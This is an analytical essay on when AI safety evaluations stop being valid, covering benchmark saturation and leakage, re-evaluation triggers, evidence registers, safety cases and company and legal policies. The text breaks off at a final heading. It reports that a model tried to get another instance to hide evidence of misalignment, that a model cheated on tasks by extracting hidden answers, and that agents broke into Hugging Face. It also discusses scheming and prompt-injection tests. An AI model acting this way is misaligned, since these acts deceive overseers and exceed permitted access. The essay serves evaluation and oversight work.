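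Other AI systems, including copies of the same model, are also part of the surroundings. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported that OpenAI had seen the model attempt to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment (METR, 2026). A model can't do this in a test that runs only one instance. Such a test covers a smaller share of actual use as more users run several agents side by side.

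Outside defences can reduce the risk from a model even when its capabilities haven't changed. The same newsletter reports that the United States now has a national policy for nucleic acid screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA and RNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. If suppliers follow it, a model that can help someone design a dangerous sequence poses less risk than before, because that person will find it harder to get the sequence made. The size of the reduction depends on how many suppliers comply, which a model's test score doesn't measure.

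Defenders can also fall behind. Suppose a software maker can fix 20 security flaws a week. It keeps up while outsiders find 15 a week, but if better AI tools raise that to 60, it will have 400 unfixed flaws after ten weeks. When known flaws were fixed within days, evaluators might reasonably have called a model low-risk if it could exploit known flaws but not find new ones. With 400 flaws unfixed, that model is much more dangerous, though it would get the same score on the same test.

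Uplift studies go out of date in the same way, because the control group is meant to show what people could do without the model. If a rival has since released an equally capable model, the original model adds less than its study found, even though the total danger to the public may have grown. A developer can then report the smaller uplift honestly and still mislead people about the total danger.

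### Tests that no longer separate models

A saturated test is a particular problem when developers use low scores as evidence of safety. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (Transformer, January 2025), Lawrence Chan of METR said that AI companies implicitly relied on the argument that a model can't help build a bioweapon if it fails a biology quiz. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that OpenAI used, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score on such a test doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the developer then needs another reason to believe that it isn't.

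METR's time horizon was designed to keep rising with ability for as long as possible, but it ran into the same problem. METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, its time horizon falls among or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

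METR has since moved to fewer, harder tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five, during ten business days of access (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that models still do badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. So models can saturate a test of work that a program can check while remaining weak at work that needs judgement.

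### Leaked and faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model gets the bug report and the code and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and tracked the same kind of ability as a measure of risk under its safety framework. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like saturation.

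OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults in the benchmark itself. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of these problems had material faults. In 35.5%, the hidden tests were so narrow that they rejected correct fixes. One required the fix to contain a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the report didn't ask for, such as fixes for two other bugs.

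The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were mostly hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A capable model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was fixing, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Leakage matters more when problems are faulty, because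 a model trained on the answer can meet requirements that the question left out.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be legitimate fixes that happened to match a strict test. Others may come from weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, a fault that human reviewers flagged in 9.4% of the tasks.

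Such faults make a model look more capable than it is, and an audit that focuses on failures will tend to miss them. OpenAI selected the first 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, so that audit was much better at finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. Unfair failures are the greater worry in a dangerous-capability test, and undeserved passes in a safeguard test, because they make the model look safer than it is.

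Saturation is likely if strong and weaker models all score near the top but differ on harder items. Leakage is likely if a model recites items, passes ones that nobody could solve from the question alone, or does much better on published items than on new ones of equal difficulty. Items are probably faulty if capable models keep failing them with answers that experts accept. OpenAI needed engineers to read individual answers to tell which problem it had, because the slow rise in the overall score was consistent with all of these problems.

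### Mistaking a new test for a new system

Probably the most common misdiagnosis is to mistake a change in the test for a change in the system. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the 228-task suite and re-estimated models it had already measured. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Someone who saw only the two GPT-5 figures, and didn't know that the tasks had changed, could easily conclude that OpenAI had quietly improved the model.

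The trend also changed. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. Over a year, that means growth of about 4.6-fold versus 6.9-fold, a large enough difference to affect when a developer plans its next round of tests. The two trends used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty.

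METR could say this with some confidence because it had changed one thing at a time. It was also moving to new testing software, so it ran the old tasks on both the old and new software for five models. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old software and 270 on the new, so the software couldn't explain the rise to 320. The remaining possible explanations were the new tasks and chance. All these estimates are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.5 on the new suite is 170 to 729 minutes.

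A scoring rule can matter far more than the choice of tasks. METR's summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, its usual rule, Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the figure is over 270 hours. Throwing out the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data at all. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond its rivals.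 It also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so even a small edit to a task could move the score. (Whether a model behaves differently because it recognises the test is a separate problem.)

A change in the tasks people give AI agents can also look like a change in the agents' ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. According to the Russian report, the company cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The effect could be sizeable, since agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running models. If a team gave its agents only these two jobs and raised the share of monitoring from 30% to 60%, their success rate would rise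 from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the agents.

Usage figures can also differ because of how they are measured. The 2025 study of ChatGPT found that information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use in the year after July 2024. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's newer series shows a rise from 16.7% to only 18.3% over almost the same months. Both used the same instructions for classifying messages, but the study took one message from each conversation, while the newer series samples messages. Joining the end of the study's series to the start of the newer one would show a false drop from 24% to 16.7%.

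A company should keep a frozen copy of the system it tested, along with the original test items and grader, so that it can compare the old and new versions of each.

| What changed | What the comparison shows | What the company sees in use |
|---|---|---|
| System | The current system and the frozen copy score differently on the same items with the same grader | Failure rates move within each kind of task |
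| Users | The scores match | The mix of people, tasks or conversation lengths moves, while failure rates within each kind of task hold steady |
| Surroundings | The scores match | Failures are as common as before, but each one does more or less damage |
| Test | The frozen copy scores differently on the new items or with the new grader | No matching change in behaviour |

Several of these changes can happen in the same month, on top of the usual variation between runs. A frozen copy of the model is often the hardest part for an outsider to obtain. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its old suite, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

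## Setting the conditions under which a result expires

A company can learn that something has changed since its test by comparing its records and frozen copies, but that doesn't oblige anyone to act. A product team facing a launch deadline can nearly always find a reason why the old result still holds. So when the company first obtains a result, it should decide what would invalidate it, before it knows which changes it will want to make.

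A re-evaluation trigger is a date, event or measurement, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to test again. Few people seem to write such conditions down. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, examined 34 documents that tell AI agents how to behave and found that none stated when it would stop being valid. All five AI models that scored the documents gave each one zero on this point, but they used a scheme Zietsman designed, so this isn't an independent audit.

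### Dates, events and measurements

A date is the simplest trigger. Retesting on a set date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, so it can catch slow changes in users and surroundings that never appear in a list of updates. But if a company retests every 90 days, a harmful change made at a random time will go untested for 45 days on average. The company also pays for many tests of systems that haven't changed.

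*The AI Evaluability Gap* argues that the interval should follow the measured rate at which evidence loses its force. As an illustration, it has confidence in a decision fall from C₀ to C₀e^(−λt) after t months, where λ is the rate of decay. If the decision needs confidence of at least τ, the evidence lasts for

t = ln(C₀/τ) / λ

With C₀ = 0.95 and λ = 0.05 a month, evidence for a decision that needs 0.80 lasts 3.4 months, and evidence for one that needs 0.90 lasts about one month. The same test result expires sooner when people use it to justify something more dangerous. The paper gives no measured λ and warns that real evidence often loses its value in jumps. A company could still make a rough estimate of how long its results last from its past retests. If one in four quarterly retests has overturned the earlier result, three months is too long for a claim that has to be right 90% of the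 time.

An event trigger, such as a new model version, tool or permission, can require a test before the change reaches customers. It misses changes that nobody logs and changes that the company didn't make, such as a new attack method or customers who stop reading what they approve. The amount of testing rises with the number of updates, and people will argue about whether a particular update counts as a trigger.

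A measurement trigger requires a test when a capability score or incident rate crosses a threshold, whatever the cause. If the trigger relies on incidents, some harm has to happen first, and random variation makes the threshold hard to set. Suppose a company considers two incidents a month acceptable and retests whenever it sees five or more. If incidents are independent and the true rate stays at two, it will run a needless retest about one month in 19. If the true rate doubles to four, it has only a 37% chance of reaching five in any given month, so it will take nearly three months on average to notice. A quiet month also proves little about the safeguards because, as Srivastava points out, monitoring can show whether a threshold has been crossed but not whether the controls work. The company therefore also needs scheduled drills in which it makes something fail on purpose.

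Some results expire when an assumption fails, even though no date has passed and nobody has logged an event. Zietsman illustrates this with ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a table of correct manoeuvres, but the table assumes perfect sensors and cooperative aircraft. If another aircraft doesn't cooperate, the assurance no longer holds, however well the network matches the table. Zietsman considers failed assumptions a less mature kind of trigger than dates and events. The practical answer is probably to write down each assumption and find a way to measure whether it still holds. If the coding assistant's safety depends on programmers reading its changes, the company could track how many changes they approve within five seconds.

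### The Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava's R-BED method combines these triggers in an Evidence Validity Register, which has one entry for each piece of evidence that a claim or a permission to operate relies on. An entry contains:

- the claim, with pointers to the test and its logs
- the exact configuration and the operating conditions of the test
- the date of the evidence, its uncertainty and its owner
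- a review-by date and, optionally, a later hard expiry, after which the evidence can't support the claim
- the events that would invalidate it, which are compulsory if the claim concerns severe or irreversible harm
- the reassessment required if one of those events occurs
- the components that the evidence depends on, and whether a permission to operate relies on it

A permission can't outlast the hard expiry of the evidence it depends on. Srivastava also suggests a maximum of 90 days for permissions where the risk is greatest and 365 days where it is lowest, but offers these figures only as illustrations. (Company policies and laws set intervals of their own.)

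The owner of an entry declares each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The default effects are:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

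If a change has "no effect", the company only records it. If it requires a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the evidence needs a retest, nobody may use it for a new decision until the test has been rerun, and it can support an existing permission only until a set deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim becomes "unresolved", which Srivastava distinguishes from "safe". Whoever granted a permission must reconsider it when evidence behind it needs a retest or becomes invalid.

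An entry that declares no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a team can't avoid retests by leaving the list blank. It could still avoid some by omitting a component whose changes would require them.

### Adding web access to the coding assistant

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant has four results from January, all invented for this example, including the test in which the assistant obeyed none of 300 planted instructions. In each result's entry, the company records how much the result depends on which tools the assistant can use. The company then adds web access and classifies it as a major change, because the assistant can now read attackers' pages and send passwords out.

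| January evidence | Claim | Dependence on the tool list | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeyed none of 300 planted instructions | Fewer than 1% of hidden instructions succeed | Critical | Invalid |
| It failed to break into a set of practice computers | It adds little to an attacker's ability | Relevant | Retest |
| It refused 490 of 500 requests for malware | It refuses nearly all openly harmful requests | Peripheral | Review |
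| A server blocked 300 forced attempts to open other customers' files | It can't read other customers' files | None | No effect |

Rerunning the same 300 projects wouldn't make the result valid again, because none of those attacks comes from a web page. The entry should therefore specify what the new test must cover. The company also needs to choose an acceptable failure rate before it tests. January's 300 clean trials could only put the rate below 1%, and by Srivastava's figures, getting below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. The company may well want the stricter limit despite the extra trials, because a successful attack can now send the passwords somewhere.

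The break-in test needs to be rerun with the browser on, since the assistant can now look up how to exploit a flaw. A person can judge whether browsing is likely to affect refusals of the malware requests, and order a new test if that isn't clear. The result about other customers' files remains valid because a server enforces that limit regardless of what the model tries to do.

These outcomes depend a lot on whether the team calls a change "major". If it had called web access a minor change, the planted-instruction result would only need a retest, the break-in result would only need a review, and the malware result would stand. The team that wants to launch often chooses the label. Srivastava's rules close part of this loophole, because evidence awaiting a retest can't support an expansion of what the system may do. The launch would have to wait for the planted-instruction retest, but not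 for a break-in retest.

A more serious gap is that Srivastava's rules don't cover added components. They match a change only to the components that each entry declares. If the January entries had named the file editor and the program runner separately, adding the browser would match neither, and none of the four results would expire. The company avoids this by declaring a dependency on the whole list of tools, in effect "these two tools and no others".

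The default table also grades changes one at a time. A patch to a relevant component doesn't affect a result's status, so a team could rewrite an entire system prompt line by line without triggering a review. Srivastava acknowledges that the method doesn't model accumulated patches and advises companies to set a limit on them. Combinations of larger changes need the same attention, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o.

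### Safety cases and how long they last

A safety case starts with one broad claim about a system in a particular use and divides it into narrower claims until each rests on evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, doubts that would undermine a claim if they were right. When evidence expires, this structure makes it possible to trace the invalid result to every claim that relied on it. If the coding assistant's planted-instruction result becomes invalid, the company loses support for "attackers can't steal passwords" and therefore for "the assistant is safe enough to sell". It can still claim that the assistant doesn't expose other customers' files.

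In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, companies maintain a safety case for as long as the system operates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that AI developers should do the same. At a minimum, a developer would state what triggers a reassessment, use near misses and other operational data to update its list of hazards, and specify the model version, deployment context and capability levels outside which the case no longer holds.

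The case under review concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm this way because it would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested it lacked at least one. According to the reviewers, DeepMind extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months, a boundary they called informal because it wasn't tied to anything measurable.

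The reviewers worried most that DeepMind would spend those months trying to add the abilities that the safety case relied on the model not having. A model that plans well, thinks creatively and understands what people believe is more useful to customers but also better able to deceive them. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a summary published with the model, describes a different approach, in which DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays under the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the dangerous level either. That is reasonable only if the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the growth expected between rounds. METR's time horizons, for example,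 doubled every 131 days on its newer task suite, which is about 1.9-fold growth in four months. To last four months, a threshold on that scale would have to be at roughly half the dangerous level. Time horizon doesn't measure stealth, but a developer could justify a period of validity in the same way, by estimating the growth and setting the margin to match.

Outside review also takes up much of a period that short. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. Had they started on the day of publication, only one of the four months would have been left when they finished. However, the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, in which case a vague expiry would matter less.

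Two of the reviewers later worked on a case with a firmer boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The top claim is that the agent, including any updated version, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm covers a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

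The claim about catching harmful code applies to a specified model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new configuration passes the tests. The team can still get some use from the agent while retesting, so it is less tempted to ignore the rule.

The example is fictional, and the evidence for its new controls is still "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues also list open doubts, including that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure and that employees may change their behaviour as they get used to the agent. That change wouldn't trigger a retest, because the configuration doesn't include the people. The short period can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If the company renewed the claim four times a year with the risk at its limit each time, the annual risk would be about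 1 in 2,500.

Expiry also doesn't affect code that has already shipped. If the agent loses its merge rights in May, the code it wrote in April stays in robots on a factory floor. If the company confirms that the agent was scheming, it plans to remove the agent's contributions from every build since the last clean version, audit the products that contain its code, and recall any that fail the audit.

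### Aviation tools and medical devices

Aviation engineers use software tools to help certify aircraft software, and the tools themselves must be qualified under a standard called DO-330. Zietsman describes three cases in which an applicant wants to use a qualified tool again:

- If the tool, its requirements, its supporting records and its operating environment are all the same, no requalification is necessary.
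- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must demonstrate that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. Otherwise, the earlier qualification doesn't carry over.
- If the tool has changed, it must be requalified, but an impact analysis can show which parts of the earlier work remain valid.

In aviation, a qualification is presumed invalid after a change unless the applicant proves otherwise. With AI products, people usually assume an old result still holds until something goes wrong. The aviation default seems better for dangerous uses, because the company that made the change knows the most about it and is best able to provide the evidence.

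DO-330 also judges a change by whether it alters how the tool's outputs relate to the certification objectives they serve, regardless of how small the change appears. This is a useful correction to the R-BED table, where a small change to something critical may get only a review. For example, deleting one line from a system prompt could remove the instruction never to send files from the coding assistant to outside addresses.

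Equivalence is harder to prove for an AI system than for an ordinary tool. The same input can produce different outputs, and Zietsman notes that European aviation regulators have acknowledged that the link between a learned system's requirements and its behaviour is statistical. If a bank wants to use the coding assistant after a games studio has tested it, the company can't show by analysis alone that the assistant will behave the same way. It has to test the assistant on enough projects like the bank's to rule out a difference that matters.

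The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a more permissive approach, called a predetermined change control plan. As Zietsman summarises it, the manufacturer defines in advance which types of change an algorithm may undergo and which performance specifications would trigger a new submission. The manufacturer therefore makes much of its case once, before it has a particular update to defend.

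A plan of this kind for the coding assistant might allow further training on new programming languages, provided that the assistant still passes the planted-instruction and malware tests. The plan wouldn't cover adding web access, which would need a full evaluation. It would work well when the company can foresee and measure the risks of a change, which is easier for a device that reads one kind of scan than for a general assistant. The sycophantic GPT-4o update could have met the conditions of such a plan, because none of OpenAI's launch tests covered sycophancy.

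### Whether strict expiry would stop all updates

One objection to expiry conditions is that companies change their products too often for them to work. If the coding assistant gets two updates a week and a full evaluation takes two weeks, as the AI Security Institute's automated tests can, the company would make 104 updates a year but complete only 26 evaluations, running one at a time. If every update cancelled every result, the company would have to stop most updates, including security fixes, or operate almost permanently on expired evidence. That rule could make the product less safe, and people would soon ignore it.

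Proportional retesting is a good answer to much of this. Srivastava works through four changes to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, backed by four pieces of evidence. If every change invalidated all the evidence, the company would have to run 16 new tests. Under the default table, it has to run only four, plus two reviews. A prompt patch affects none of the evidence, and even a major model change leaves one piece unaffected. However, Srivastava chose the dependencies to fit the example, so these numbers illustrate the rules but can't be used to estimate how much effort a real company would save.

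The savings also depend on what the company changes. In the coding assistant's register, the planted-instruction, break-in and malware results all depend critically on the model, so a major update to the weights would invalidate all three and leave only the result about other customers' files valid. The savings could be large for a company that mostly edits prompts and connects tools, but would be very small for one that retrains its model every few weeks.

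That developer could combine its weight updates into fewer releases. It could also rely more on limits that a server enforces outside the model, since evidence about those limits can remain valid after the model is retrained. Neither change would help much with harms that come from what the model says, such as bad medical advice or flattery, because no server can reliably block those. For such harms, frequent weight updates require frequent testing, and a developer that can't afford the tests should probably update less often.

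Nobody has shown that a company can keep such a register at a reasonable cost. Srivastava lists this as an untested hypothesis, along with the claim that the method's rules would block unsupported decisions without blocking many good ones.

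## What company policies and laws require after release

Current company policies and laws are much looser than an evidence register. Several require developers to review a model after release, and a few set a date for that review. But the developer usually decides whether anything has changed enough to matter.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required comprehensive tests every three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late. In October 2024, it changed the policy to require tests after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic explained that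 the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It gives test results, describes the safeguards and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy no longer sets a fixed interval for testing, and Anthropic doesn't promise to rerun the tests for each report, so a new report can use old results.

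Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date may not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It will generally disclose changes to the safeguards on a model that is already public in the next Risk Report, which could be months later.

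Anthropic also made a firmer promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, it has committed to delaying only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defends it partly by arguing that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

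### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's rules for severe risks. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test models at every doubling of effective compute during training and not to release any that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed the release policy in April 2025. The company could now consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

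The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require testing at set intervals. OpenAI must do a new assessment when it plans to release a frontier model, or when a significant change in how it deploys an existing model means the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. It must also reassess a model if a small update turns out to have unexpectedly increased its abilities. This last requirement is a bit circular, since OpenAI may have to test the updated model to discover the increase.

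In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

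OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. These reviews constrain release, but they don't force OpenAI to test a model again afterward, because public release is the last stage.

OpenAI covers its legal duties after release in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also says it records foreseeable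 conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk might fail, which is close to writing an expiry condition.

Every six months, the company decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice

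The first exemption is too broad. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic without obviously making it more capable. After a change like that, OpenAI could skip the six-monthly update and would have to notice the problem some other way.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training progress. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It then assesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one.

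### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't specify how often the developer must repeat the evaluation.

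The Code of Practice sets the intervals. A developer can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's list of exceptions closely follows the Code's. One difference is that OpenAI's exception for an unchanged model mentions only capabilities, while the Code's also mentions propensities and affordances (roughly, what the model's tools and settings let it do).

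The Code also requires an update whenever the developer has reason to think its justification no longer holds. Its examples cover most of the ways in which a result goes stale:

- the model gains tools, computing time or further training
- people use it or build it into other systems in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss involves it or a similar model
- new developments undermine the old tests or provide much better ones

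A developer that changes a model deliberately should finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories must also run lighter tests at trigger points they define, monitor models after release, and review their whole framework at least once a year.

The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The incident can be grounds for a new evaluation, though the report doesn't involve one.

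### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessment. The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, but must explain in its framework how it makes that decision.

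Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Developers have no fixed date for retesting a model that is already public.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as violating a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" remains legally unclear.

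New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Laws like these give companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a promise in a legal framework can cost them money. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main safety policy separate from the document they use to meet legal requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. The separation also has an innocent explanation, since the laws and the companies define catastrophic risk differently. But it means readers can't assume a regulator could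 enforce a company's most ambitious promise.

### The duties side by side

| Instrument | What triggers another look | Fixed interval | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary) | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases; yearly outside check of procedure | Internal investigation; the board hears of material safety risks |
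| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpected jump in ability | None | Internal advisory group; company leaders decide; a board committee oversees | No outside penalty |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (written to meet legal duties) | Reason to believe the basis for accepting a risk no longer holds | Decision on updating reports every 6 months; framework review every 12 | OpenAI, with regulators in the EU and California | Penalties under the laws it serves |
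| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (voluntary) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None | Google DeepMind | No outside penalty |
| EU AI Act (binding) and Code of Practice (voluntary) | Material changes in the model, its use or the tests; serious incidents | Report update every 6 months, with exceptions; framework review every 12 | EU AI Office; independent evaluators in some cases | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
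| SB 53 (binding) | A new or substantially modified model; critical incidents | Framework review every 12 months; summary of internal risks every 3 | California's emergency services office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified model; safety incidents | Framework review every 12 months | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

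Penalties are useful only if someone enforces them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case may help show how much a state can do when a developer's controls fail. However, the duties states impose may not last. According to thezvi, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced much of state law with federal rules.

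### Independent gradings

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues placed continuous monitoring under "risk treatment", together with safeguards. The median score in that category was 21%. A company that combined the best practices in the industry would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better by copying their competitors. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

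These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the grading involves a lot of judgement. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so they are poor evidence of how the companies compare in late 2026.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of twelve company policies contains, without grading them. Nine of the twelve address how often to evaluate models. The exceptions are Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. A policy can count as addressing frequency without containing a number, so this is weak evidence that nine companies retest on a schedule. All twelve explain how the company will update the policy itself.

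### Fixed dates and event triggers

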